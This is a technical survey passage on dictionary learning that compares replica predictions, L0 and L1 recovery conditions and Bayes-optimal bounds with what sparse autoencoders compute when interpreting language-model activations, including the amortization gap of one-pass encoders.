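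The expansion was tested on an easier problem, denoising the symmetric matrix $XX^{\top}$ when $X$ and the noise are Gaussian. The goal is to estimate the product, not $X$ itself. Random matrix theory gives the exact error, and a known spectral method, the rotationally invariant estimator, attains it by keeping the eigenvectors of the data and shrinking the eigenvalues. In simulations with matrices of 3,000 rows, the estimator's error closely matched the theory.

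The earlier approximation amounts to shrinking each matrix entry separately, and its error is higher than optimal. The gap is small at small α, where $X$ has many more columns than rows, and widens as α grows. Adding the third-order term, the first correction in the symmetric problem, brings the error close to optimal at small α. The test suggests that an approximation that works for a very overcomplete dictionary may be poor for a square one, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate the dictionary-learning thresholds are. The corrected equations do not yet provide a practical algorithm, because simple iterations either diverged or returned zero.

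Barbier and Macris (2021), in *Statistical limits of dictionary learning*, changed the replica calculation. The old calculation describes the agreement between two posterior samples of the dictionary by one average overlap. They kept the whole matrix of overlaps between columns and described it by the distribution of its singular values, which retains the correlations that the Gaussian assumption loses. They believe the resulting formulas are exact for Gaussian noise, but the formulas contain difficult optimization problems over distributions. They checked the formulas analytically in one special case and left the general solution to future work, so they obtained no new values of $\gamma_F$ or $\gamma_M$.

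### Two phases for discrete priors

*On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), partly supports the old equations. The data are again a noisy version of $XX^{\top}$, but the entries of $X$ come from a non-Gaussian distribution, such as ±1 with equal probability. Their simulations suggest that the problem has two phases.

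When the signal is weak, only the mean and variance of the prior matter. The error in estimating $XX^{\top}$ is the same as for a Gaussian $X$, the rotationally invariant estimator is optimal, and $X$ itself cannot be recovered. When the signal is strong enough, an estimator that uses the full prior does better, and $X$ can be recovered up to the order and signs of its columns. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the equations obtained with Sakata and Kabashima's method are exact in this strong-signal phase. In the weak-signal phase, they use the known formula for Gaussian factors instead.

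They proved that the Gaussian formula must fail for a discrete prior when the signal is strong enough. The data cannot contain more information about $X$ than the entropy of $X$, which is $\ln 2$ per entry when the entries are ±1. Under a Gaussian prior, the information keeps growing as the noise falls and eventually exceeds this limit. This refuted a conjecture that only the mean and variance of the prior matter at every signal strength.

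The same kind of argument applies to sparse codes, whose nonzeros are continuous. When α < 1 and the noise is very weak, information under a Gaussian prior grows like $\tfrac12 MP\log(1/\Delta)$. With Bernoulli-Gaussian codes it can grow no faster than $\tfrac12(MN+\rho NP)\log(1/\Delta)$, because there are only $MN+\rho NP$ continuous unknowns. The second rate is lower exactly when γ exceeds the counting bound $\gamma_S$, so above that bound sparsity must improve on the Gaussian formula once the noise is weak enough. This argument does not use replicas, but it concerns the product $DX$ and does not prove that one can identify the factors.

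The evidence for the two phases comes from small matrices, with 10 to 40 rows in one set of simulations. The matrices in that set had half as many columns as rows (α = 2), so the factor was not overcomplete. Monte Carlo sampling reached the better solution there only from a sufficiently informative starting point. This suggests that the symmetric problem also has a hard phase, but the failure of one type of algorithm at small sizes can't establish that every efficient algorithm fails.

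### Work in 2025 and 2026

Semerjian (2025), in *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems*, calls the understanding of factorization at this scale unsatisfactory and suggests that symmetries may explain part of the difficulty. To allow for reordered columns, an error measure for the factors can compare the estimate with the closest equivalent version of the true factors, but the posterior mean is then generally no longer the best estimator. The number of equivalent versions also grows with the size of the problem. Measuring error on the product of the factors avoids this difficulty because all equivalent versions have the same product.

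He, Chen and colleagues took that approach in *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026). Their algorithm alternates between shrinking singular values and denoising individual entries. They applied it to robust principal component analysis, which separates a matrix of reduced rank from sparse errors. In tests with 2,000-by-2,000 matrices, it succeeded over a wider range of ranks and error densities than three existing methods. One of these, BiG-AMP, is a message-passing algorithm that estimates both factors and uses the same approximation as the 2016 theory. The new algorithm's predicted error also agreed well with simulations, although the prediction depends on a new, unproved Gaussian conjecture. The algorithm does not recover a dictionary, and the sparse matrix in this problem contains the errors rather than the code.

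In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) develop a related theory for a neural network that learns from the outputs of a random network with the same architecture. With enough data, the optimal learner recovers the random network's weights, but training algorithms can get stuck at worse solutions that the theory also predicts. Because this is supervised learning, the thresholds do not carry over to dictionary learning.

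### Which thresholds remain reliable

The counting bound $\gamma_S$ is still a valid lower limit because it does not depend on the replica calculation. It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that this many samples also suffice. The success solution has zero posterior variance, so the first missing correction vanishes there, and Barbier and colleagues expect the old equations to hold in the phase where the factors are recoverable. If they are right, an optimal learner needs a number of samples proportional to $N$ whenever α > ρ.

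The limit at the Bayes-AMP line also survives as a statement about the codes, because it applies even when the true dictionary is known.

The value of $\gamma_F$ is much less reliable. For Gaussian codes with no sparsity, replacing $D$ by $DU$ and $X$ by $U^{\top}X$ for any rotation $U$ changes neither the data nor the probabilities, so the individual columns of $D$ cannot be identified at any $\gamma$. The equations still predict that learning starts at $1/\alpha$ in this case, because near the failure solution they depend only on the variance of the codes.

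The value of $\gamma_M$ is also approximate, because both factors are uncertain in the middle solution and the missing terms do not vanish and could move the threshold in either direction. In the example with 1,000 columns, the minimum of 1,667 samples is therefore firm, but 3,841 is only an estimate of how many message passing needs. Practical implementations may need more, since bilinear message passing often has trouble converging.

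## Dictionary learning with L0 and L1 penalties

The Bayes-optimal learner uses the true priors to average over every dictionary and code that could have produced the data. Most dictionary learning methods instead choose a single pair that fits the data well and has a small L0 or L1 penalty. For L0, a replica calculation predicts how many samples are needed to recover the true dictionary. For L1, theorems give conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum, but in some simple cases it is not.

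### The replica prediction for L0

A year before their Bayes-optimal analysis, Sakata and Kabashima (2012), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, studied least squares with a fixed number of nonzeros. The true pair $D^0, X^0$ produces noiseless data $Y = N^{-1/2}D^0X^0$, and the learner solves

$$\min_{D,X}\;\|Y - N^{-1/2}DX\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|D\|^2 = MN,\;\; \|X\|_0 = \theta NP,$$

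where $\|X\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries and $\theta \ge \rho$ is the density that the learner assumes. The true pair has zero cost, so the question is whether unrelated pairs can reach zero too.

The replica-symmetric calculation reduces the code to a problem for one coefficient:

$$\min_x\Big\{\tfrac12\hat Q x^2 - hx + \lambda|x|^{\epsilon}\Big\}, \qquad \epsilon\to 0.$$

Here $h$ is a Gaussian input whose variance is larger where the true coefficient is nonzero. The solution is hard thresholding of $h/\hat Q$, where $\lambda$ sets the threshold so that a fraction $\theta$ of the coefficients pass.

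The resulting equations have a success solution, in which both factors are correct, and a failure solution, in which neither has any correlation with the truth. In the failure solution all inputs follow one Gaussian distribution, and the learner keeps the largest fraction $\theta$ of them. Let $v$ be the threshold in standard deviations, so that a standard Gaussian exceeds $v$ with probability $\theta/2$. The effective density is

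$$\theta_{\text{eff}} = \theta + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;v\,e^{-v^2/2}.$$

The second term is the extra freedom that comes from choosing which coefficients to keep. The sum also equals the share of a Gaussian vector's squared length that its largest entries carry, which is 44% for the largest tenth. Solving the equations for the failure solution shows that an unrelated dictionary leaves the following fraction of the data's variance unexplained:

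$$1 - \Big(\sqrt{\theta_{\text{eff}}/\alpha} + 1/\sqrt{\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

The first term in the parentheses comes from choosing the best support for each sample, and the second from adapting the dictionary to the samples. If they add up to one or more, an unrelated dictionary fits perfectly and the cost cannot single out the true one. Learning therefore requires $\alpha > \theta_{\text{eff}}$ and

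$$\gamma > \gamma_F = \frac{\alpha}{(\sqrt\alpha - \sqrt{\theta_{\text{eff}}})^2}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = \rho = 0.1$, $v$ is 1.645 and $\theta_{\text{eff}}$ is $0.1 + 0.339 = 0.439$. The square roots of $\alpha$ and $\theta_{\text{eff}}$ are 0.7071 and 0.6628, and their difference of 0.0443 gives $\gamma_F \approx 254.5$. A dictionary with 1,000 columns would need about 254,500 samples, compared with 1,250 under the Bayes-optimal bound. The result is very sensitive to the density, as the table for $\alpha = 0.5$ shows.

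| Density ρ | Effective density | L0 threshold $\gamma_F$ | Bayes-optimal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 2.9 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.279 | 15.6 | 1.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.439 | 254.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.490 | 10,800 | 1.32 |

Above a density of about 0.124, $\theta_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds 0.5 and the formula gives no finite threshold.

### Why the L0 threshold is probably too high

Hard thresholding is discontinuous, which makes the replica-symmetric solution unstable, as it does when the dictionary is known. Sakata and Kabashima therefore doubt that their analysis is exact, but they speculate that $\gamma_F$ is an upper bound on the true threshold. Replica symmetry breaking could only raise the objective value of the failure solution, while that of the true pair would stay at zero. The derivation also treats the entries of $DX$ as jointly Gaussian, which later work showed to be false when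 both $D$ and $X$ are unknown.

Counting unknowns suggests that the bound is very loose. For a given support, $D$ and $X$ contain $MN + \theta NP$ free entries, so the data matrices they can produce form a set of at most that dimension in a space of dimension $MP$. There are finitely many supports, so when $\gamma > \alpha/(\alpha-\theta)$, a random data matrix has probability zero of lying in any of these sets. With $\theta = \rho$, accidental exact fits should therefore disappear at the Bayes-optimal bound of 1.25. Most of the gap between 1.25 and 254.5 probably comes from the approximation, not from the L0 criterion. But the counting argument applies only to exact fits, so an unrelated dictionary might still fit almost perfectly somewhat above 1.25.

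The success solution supports the lower figure, because it becomes stable at $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-\rho)$ when the learner assumes the correct density. Sakata and Kabashima checked this numerically by counting the independent ways to change $D^0$ and $X^0$ slightly without changing their product. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this number grew like $N^2$ below $\gamma = 1.25$ and only like $N$ above it. The remaining freedom prevents exact identification, but its effect on the error per entry vanishes as $N$ grows. Assuming too high a density raises the number of samples needed. With $\theta = 0.12$ instead of 0.1, their formula gives a stability threshold of 1.9.

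All these thresholds describe the global minimizer, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently. Sakata and Kabashima (2013) called the L0 scheme "naive" and replaced it with the posterior mean.

### What an L1 calculation would have to change

There appears to be no published replica calculation of how many samples L1 dictionary learning needs. The existing L1 results assume a known dictionary. For example, *Analysis of Sparse Representations Using Bi-Orthogonal Dictionaries* (Vehkaperä, Kabashima and colleagues, 2012) covers a dictionary made of two random orthogonal matrices side by side, so that $\alpha = 0.5$. L1 recovers densities up to 0.193 if the nonzeros are spread evenly over the two halves, the same limit as for a Gaussian matrix, and up to 0.227 if they all lie in one half.

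In the one-coefficient problem, an L1 penalty would replace $\lambda|x|^{\epsilon}$ with $\lambda|x|$, turning hard thresholding into soft thresholding. Soft thresholding has no jump, so the coefficients at the threshold would no longer add to the effective density. The argument that replica symmetry must fail would then no longer apply, though replica symmetry could still fail for other reasons.

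The comparison between success and failure also changes. With noiseless data and $\alpha < 1$, almost any dictionary fits exactly with dense codes, so dictionaries have to be compared by the sum of absolute values they give. This is easy to calculate in the large-sample limit for a random dictionary unrelated to the true one, because state evolution then applies to each sample separately. For $\alpha = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the smallest average absolute coefficient is 0.21 with a random dictionary, against 0.08 for the true codes, so the true dictionary has a much smaller penalty when samples are plentiful. Finding a threshold in $\gamma$ would require calculating the same minimum for dictionaries that have adapted to a limited number of samples, and the Gaussian assumption would make that calculation doubtful as well.

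### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

Rigorous work on L1 has mostly asked an easier question: does every small change to the true dictionary raise the cost? Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied

$$\min_{D,X}\sum_{i,\mu}|X_{i\mu}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad DX = Y,$$

with columns of length one. They proved that for a square dictionary ($\alpha = 1$) with sufficiently small inner products between columns, and Bernoulli-Gaussian codes, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability once $P \ge CN\log N$. The constant $C$ depends on the density. The older combinatorial guarantees also required every sample to be sparse, whereas this model allows some samples to have many nonzeros.

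The condition on the inner products follows from a small perturbation. Tilt column $j$ towards column $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. To keep the fit exact, coefficient $x_i$ must change by $-\varepsilon x_j$. Where $x_i$ is nonzero, this raises the cost as often as it lowers it, because the signs are random. Where $x_i$ is zero, in a fraction $1-\rho$ of the samples, the cost rises by $\varepsilon|x_j|$. If the columns have inner product $m$, restoring column $j$ to length one rescales $x_j$, which can lower the cost by $\varepsilon|m||x_j|$. The true dictionary is therefore stable against this change when

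$$|m| < 1-\rho.$$

In simulations with two columns, Gribonval and Schnass found that the same rule held for small densities, where errors were very rare when the inner product was below $1-\rho$.

With many columns, one can tilt all the others towards column $i$ at once. The resulting changes in $x_i$ partly cancel, so the cost rises less. For large $N$ the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{\rho\sum_{j\neq i}m_{ij}^2} \;<\; 1-\rho,$$

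where $m_{ij}$ is the inner product of columns $i$ and $j$. If none of these exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value, the sum is at most $N\mu^2$, and the condition allows a number of nonzeros per sample of order $1/\mu^2$. This agrees with Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, who proved a condition for square dictionaries that is sufficient and almost necessary. They showed that it carries over to finite data with a number of samples of order $N\log N$.

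The condition also implies a limit on $\rho$ that more data cannot remove. For a random square dictionary, the sum of squared inner products is close to one, so the true dictionary is a local minimum only when $\sqrt\rho < 1-\rho$, or $\rho < 0.38$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the L1 cost decreases in some direction away from the true dictionary even with unlimited samples, while the Bayes-optimal bound is only two samples per column. An orthogonal dictionary has no such limit because all its inner products are zero.

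Much less is known for $\alpha < 1$. *On the Local Correctness of $\ell^1$-minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng, Wang and Wright, 2011) proved the first local guarantee that covers overcomplete dictionaries. The guarantee assumes that each sample has exactly $k$ nonzeros, at random positions and with Gaussian values.

| Result | Dictionary | Nonzeros per sample | Samples, up to constants |
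|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | Square, small inner products | Fixed density | $N\log N$ |
| Wu and Yu | Square, inner products up to μ | Up to order $1/\mu^2$ | $N\log N$ |
| Geng and colleagues | Square or overcomplete | Up to order $1/\mu$, and at most a fixed fraction of $N$ | More than $N^3k$ |

The limit of order $1/\mu$ is severe. For a random dictionary with $M = 500$ and $N = 1000$, the largest inner product is about 0.21. The classical guarantee for a known dictionary, which has the same form, covers only two nonzeros per sample, while the L1 line for typical signals is at 193. L1 minimization also succeeded in Geng and colleagues' experiments under much weaker conditions than their theorem requires. With $P = 5N\log N$ samples and $\alpha$ of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, it recovered the dictionary when the codes were sparse enough and failed otherwise, with a fairly sharp transition.

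### From a local minimum to a trained dictionary

A local guarantee applies only once the algorithm is close to the true dictionary. The L1 cost may have minima with wrong columns, in addition to those at reordered and sign-flipped copies of the true dictionary, and Geng and colleagues point out that nothing obvious rules out exponentially many such wrong minima. Theorems of this kind do not quantify how close the starting point must be, and in high dimensions the columns of a random starting dictionary are nearly orthogonal to the true ones.

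Gribonval and Schnass studied the two-dimensional case, where one can plot the whole cost as a function of the two column angles. With 1,000 samples, a density of 0.7 and nearly orthogonal columns, the only local minima were the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its columns swapped. They hoped this result would extend to higher dimensions but did not prove it.

Some results address global recovery. Sakata and Kabashima cite one showing that on the order of $NM$ samples are enough to identify almost all dictionaries, provided $k\ln M$ is at most of order $\sqrt N$. Under this condition the density must shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the result does not cover the fixed densities of the phase diagrams. Dorrell (2026) reports in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that Hu and Huang proved global identifiability in 2023 without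 assuming a particular source of the data, but for a nonstandard formulation of the problem.

Other theorems concern the cost instead of the dictionary. Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, bounded the difference between the average cost on $P$ training samples and the expected cost on new data. With the dimensions fixed, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\log P/P}$ and holds for all dictionaries at once, so the dictionary with the lowest training cost also has nearly the lowest expected cost. But if the expected L1 cost is lowest at the wrong dictionary, more samples only bring the learned dictionary closer to that one.

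### How co-occurring features bend the learned columns

Correlated features can move the minimum away from the true dictionary. For example, suppose two true columns, a "parent" and a rarer "child", are orthogonal, and each has coefficient one whenever it is active. The parent is active in a fraction $q$ of the samples where the child is active. Suppose also that the learned parent column is correct, but the learned child column is tilted towards it by an angle $\phi$ of at most 45°.

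When the child appears alone, an exact fit needs a coefficient of $1/\cos\phi$ on the child column and $-\tan\phi$ on the parent column. When both appear, the coefficients are $1/\cos\phi$ and $1-\tan\phi$. The average L1 cost per appearance of the child is

$$\frac{1}{\cos\phi} + q + (1-2q)\tan\phi.$$

For $q \le 1/2$, the minimum is at $\phi = 0$, and the learned column is correct. For $q$ between $1/2$ and about $0.85$, the minimum satisfies $\sin\phi = 2q-1$, so at $q = 0.8$ the column is off by 37°. From $q \approx 0.85$, the column points halfway between the two features.

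At $q = 1$ the child never appears without its parent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that, in this nested case, if the codes are penalized and each sample has an optimal code, the best dictionary has one column on the parent and one on the joint direction.

A positive penalty $\lambda$ that allows some misfit adds a smaller bias. Shrinkage leaves part of the parent's coefficient unexplained, and the child column can account for some of it by tilting toward the parent. For small $\lambda$ and $q$ below one half, the best tilt in this example is about $\lambda q/(1-q)$ radians, or 0.6° at $\lambda = q = 0.1$.

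The local guarantees avoid this problem by assuming independent signs. If each coefficient is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, tilting the learned column towards the parent helps when the signs agree and hurts when they differ, so the true column is best. Geng and colleagues consider the zero mean one of the more essential assumptions of their analysis. Sparse autoencoders usually have non-negative codes, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the general case as an open problem, which is to determine when every L1 minimizer recovers the true directions and when it merges those that occur together, given the inner products, sparsity, sample size and correlations.

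### Conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet

Dorrell asked which features an optimal dictionary can contain, regardless of how the data were generated. The objective is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative codes, unit-length dictionary columns and a constant offset. Using Gribonval and Schnass's method, Dorrell derived conditions under which no small change lowers the objective.

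For two features that are each sometimes zero, let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between their columns, and let $z_2$ be the second feature's coefficient, with average $\bar z_2$. One condition is that $-c$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

among the samples where the first feature is off. If the features are sparse and independent, this quantity ranges from $-1$ to well above $1$, so any angle is allowed. If feature 2 appears only together with feature 1, it is always zero when feature 1 is off, and the only value is $-1$. The condition then requires $c = 1$, which means that the two columns are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador" as separate features if every labrador also activates "dog".

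The optimum can avoid the conflict in two ways, both observed in sparse autoencoders. In feature splitting, narrower, mutually exclusive features replace the broad one. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but is inactive whenever the narrow one is active, so the "dog" feature represents "dog, but not labrador". Neither pattern is evidence that the underlying network lacks the broad concept, because the objective produces both from hierarchical data.

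Dorrell tested the conditions on a sparse autoencoder trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among the 3,700 sufficiently active features violated the condition on the training distribution. Violations appeared when the autoencoder processed other layers, French or German text, or computer code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not show that the autoencoder found the best dictionary. Even the best dictionary may not contain the network's own features.

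Adding columns that correspond to no true feature can also lower the L1 penalty. Suppose two orthogonal features both have coefficient one. Coding them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2, while coding the same sample with a single extra column in their joint direction gives a penalty of $\sqrt2$. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that even when the dictionary contains a complete basis for a multidimensional feature, adding a direction between the basis vectors can lower the loss.

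Dorrell shows that the problem becomes convex once $N \ge P(P+1)/2$, which is 500,500 columns for 1,000 samples. One global optimum then gives every sample its own column. Far fewer columns suffice if many samples lie along the same rays from the offset, or so close to the offset that coding them would add more penalty than it would save in reconstruction error. The L1 objective alone therefore does not determine the number of true features, and allowing more columns than there are true features can lower the objective by splitting those features further.

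## What a sparse autoencoder computes compared with either estimator

A sparse autoencoder minimizes almost the same objective as L1 dictionary learning, but a fixed function computes its codes. For a sample $y$ with $M$ entries, such as a language model's internal activity on one word, the encoder and decoder are

$$\hat x = \sigma(Wy + b), \qquad \hat y = D\hat x + c.$$

The encoder weights $W$ form an $N\times M$ matrix, $b$ and $c$ are offsets, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. In the original design $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $\max(r,0)$, and training minimizes the average of

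$$\tfrac12\|y-\hat y\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \hat x_i$$

over $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ together, with dictionary columns of length one. The decoder is the linear model $y = Dx$ plus an offset, and the encoder takes the place of the estimator.

### The encoder as one denoising step

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this encoder from an iterative solver for the L1 problem. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared error and then applies the proximal map of the penalty. If the code starts at zero, the first iteration multiplies $y$ by $D^{\top}$ and applies the proximal map. Replacing $D^{\top}$ with trained weights $W$ gives the encoder. The first iteration of AMP is the same apart from scaling, so a sparse autoencoder resembles AMP stopped after one iteration.

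The activation function is then the denoiser. A ReLU with a bias of $-\theta$ returns $\max(r-\theta,0)$, which is one-sided soft thresholding. Zhu and colleagues identify the penalties that correspond to two other common activation functions, JumpReLU, which is one-sided hard thresholding, and TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest inputs.

| Denoiser | Penalty | Effect on a large input | What sets the sparsity |
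|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with negative bias | L1, non-negative | Subtracts the threshold | Penalty weight |
| JumpReLU | L0, non-negative | None | Penalty weight |
| TopK | At most $k$ nonzeros, non-negative | None | $k$ |
| Posterior mean, Bernoulli-Gaussian prior | Smooth, usually nonconvex | Shrinks it in proportion | Prior and noise level |

None of the three activation functions is a posterior mean. The posterior mean rises smoothly and is never flat, whereas the ReLU is flat below its threshold and the other two jump.

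Plain L1 training is the earlier standard, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the original recipe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe TopK as the most popular choice. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Two variants of TopK are also in use. BatchTopK fixes the average number of nonzeros over a batch, so complex samples can use more of them. Matryoshka autoencoders also require the first columns of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own, which discourages feature absorption.

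### Four differences from the L1 estimator

Even with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the autoencoder's code generally differs from the L1 estimate. The L1 estimate satisfies a condition on the residual $y - D\hat x$, which depends on the whole code. A one-pass encoder doesn't compute a residual, so it can't subtract the contributions of some features before computing the others' coefficients.

In an example that Shi and colleagues use, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other, the coefficients are non-negative, and the encoder has $W = D^{\top}$ and no bias. If one feature is active with coefficient 1, the inputs to the ReLU are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the code is exact. If two features are active with coefficient 1, the inputs are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the encoder returns both coefficients at half their true size. Non-negative L1 minimization recovers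 the coefficients exactly in both cases.

A sparse autoencoder also trains its encoder and dictionary together. L1 dictionary learning evaluates each dictionary using the best codes it allows, while the autoencoder's loss uses the codes that the current encoder produces, which cannot be better. The two methods can therefore learn different dictionaries, even if training finds the global minimum of each objective.

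The usual activation functions also make every coefficient non-negative. If the true coefficients are non-negative, this constraint lowers the L1 line. If they have both signs, the autoencoder needs two opposite columns for each feature. An exact L1 solver does no worse with the doubled columns, since splitting each coefficient into a positive and a negative part is a standard way to write basis pursuit as a linear program. But a learner has to find twice as many columns from the same samples.

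Zhu and colleagues proposed AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. They reported better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models. But on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues found that AbsTopK raised the reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.177, though it made the dictionaries from separate training runs more alike.

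Finally, researchers choose $\lambda$ or $k$ by hand for a sparse autoencoder. In AMP the threshold follows the estimated noise level, and in regression one can choose $\lambda$ by predicting held-out measurements. Reconstruction error cannot guide the choice for an autoencoder, because the encoder receives as input the same sample it has to reconstruct, and a weaker penalty generally reduces the error. TopK gives direct control over the number of nonzeros. Reaching a chosen sparsity with JumpReLU takes extensive tuning, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

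### Why one pass meets a stricter limit

An encoder's amortization gap is the difference between the codes it outputs and the best codes an unrestricted method could find. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map followed by a ReLU has such a gap for any choice of weights when $M<N$ and codes can have two or more nonzeros, even where compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery.

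Their proof compares single features with pairs. For an exact code, feature 1 alone must give an input of the right size at coordinate 1 and inputs of zero or less elsewhere. Feature 2 must do the same for coordinate 2. When both are active, their inputs add up, so coordinate 1 is still correct only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero to it. Repeating this for all pairs shows that $WD$ must be diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so its rank is $N$. But $WD$ passes through $M$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $M$.

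The theorem demands exact recovery of every sparse code, and it gives no size for the error. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, calculated the average error in a related model. A linear map compresses random sparse vectors, and a second linear map followed by a ReLU reconstructs them. In large trained networks, the input to each ReLU was the true coefficient plus nearly Gaussian interference from the others. Under the symmetry they observed, the variance of this interference, relative to the coefficient, is at least

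$$\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\left(\frac1\alpha - 1\right).$$

This is positive for every $\alpha<1$, so a one-pass encoder cannot exactly recover continuous-valued coefficients in the underdetermined case at any density, whereas L1 minimization and Bayes-AMP can do so above their lines.

The size of the loss can be calculated from the scalar problem. For signed Bernoulli-Gaussian codes with $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and a random dictionary with $\alpha=0.4$, L1 minimization and Bayes-AMP both recover the codes exactly when there is no noise. With $W$ proportional to $D^{\top}$, the interference variance is 0.25, and the best linear map lowers it to 0.15. After that map, applying the posterior mean to each input leaves a mean squared error of 30% of the signal's mean square, and the best soft threshold leaves 33%. Replacing the soft threshold with the posterior mean therefore reduces the error only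 slightly here, whereas iterating would remove it entirely.

Cowsik and colleagues reach the same conclusion for very sparse signals. Any activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, or that keeps some coordinates and drops the rest, leaves an error of at least order $\rho^2/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. Relative to the signal's mean square, this error is of order $k/M$, where $k=\rho N$ is the number of nonzeros. A one-pass encoder can therefore be accurate when few features are active compared with the data dimension.

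Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked instead what dimension is needed for a guarantee on every input. One linear map must recover all coefficients of every $k$-sparse vector with entries between $-1$ and $1$, each to within a fixed error $\epsilon$. In the notation used here, with $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, they proved that

$$M = O(k^2\log N)$$

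is enough, and that $M$ must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{N}{k}.$$

With L1 minimization, $M$ of order $k\log(N/k)$ suffices for exact recovery. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples the dimension needed for linear decoding but only about doubles it for L1. Both methods allow exponentially many features if few are active at once.

The $k^2$ arises because, in the worst case, all active features push a readout in the same direction, so each may contribute at most about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $M$ dimensions have inner products of up to about $\sqrt{\log N/M}$, and making these smaller than $\epsilon/k$ requires $M$ of order $k^2\log N$. Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound using the fact that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. They show that some readout then receives large interference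 of the same sign from at least $k$ features.

The lower bound also applies when features are either present or absent and a readout only has to classify them. They conclude from this that adding a bias and an activation function does not greatly increase the number of features that can be read out. Average inputs are easier because interference with random signs partly cancels. This is why Cowsik and colleagues' average error depends on $k/M$ instead of $k^2/M$.

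### Measuring the amortization gap

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with $N=16$, $M=8$ and three nonzeros per sample, drawn from a standard Gaussian, so $\alpha=0.5$ and $\rho\approx0.19$. They compared the usual encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer, and scored each method by the average correlation between true and estimated coefficients.

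When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the usual encoder. The gap was slightly larger with $N=1000$, $M=200$, 20 nonzeros and 500,000 samples. When the true dictionary was supplied and only the encoder was trained to reconstruct the data, the MLP's score was nearly 10% higher. Optimizing each code separately, starting from the encoder's output, gave the best score.

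The experiment with neither codes nor dictionary known used 1,024 training samples. Sparse coding, which optimizes an L1 objective for each sample during training, scored over 10% higher than the other methods on the codes and about 10% higher than the autoencoder on the dictionary. Optimizing only the codes for the autoencoder's finished dictionary gave little benefit, which suggests that a weak encoder also harms the dictionary it trains with.

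Sparse coding's lead may also come partly from its ability to output negative values, which a ReLU cannot do, since half of all Gaussian coefficients are negative. The comparison with the MLP does not have this problem, because both encoders end in the same kind of activation function.

The researchers also trained dictionaries with 16,896 columns on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 small. The usual encoder had a normalized error of 0.061 with 36 active features per sample, and the MLP had an error of 0.055 with 31. A language model then described 500 features per method, and a second instance used each description to predict where the feature was active. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the usual encoder and sparse coding. The researchers say their sparse coding was not well tuned at this scale, and they do not know why the MLP's features were easier to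 describe.

A common argument for weak encoders is that a language model may be unable to use a feature that takes an iterative solver to recover, since the model's own layers apply linear maps and simple nonlinearities. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers who made this argument did not test it. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to weak encoders too severe, because a language model builds its activations over many layers. Better descriptions of the activations do not resolve the question, because they do not show that the model uses the features.

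### Shrinkage and its remedies

The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients that the encoder detects. If one feature is active and its decoder column is correct, the training loss is lowest when the output is $\lambda$ below the true coefficient. The encoder could avoid this shrinkage by amplifying its inputs, but that would increase the training loss.

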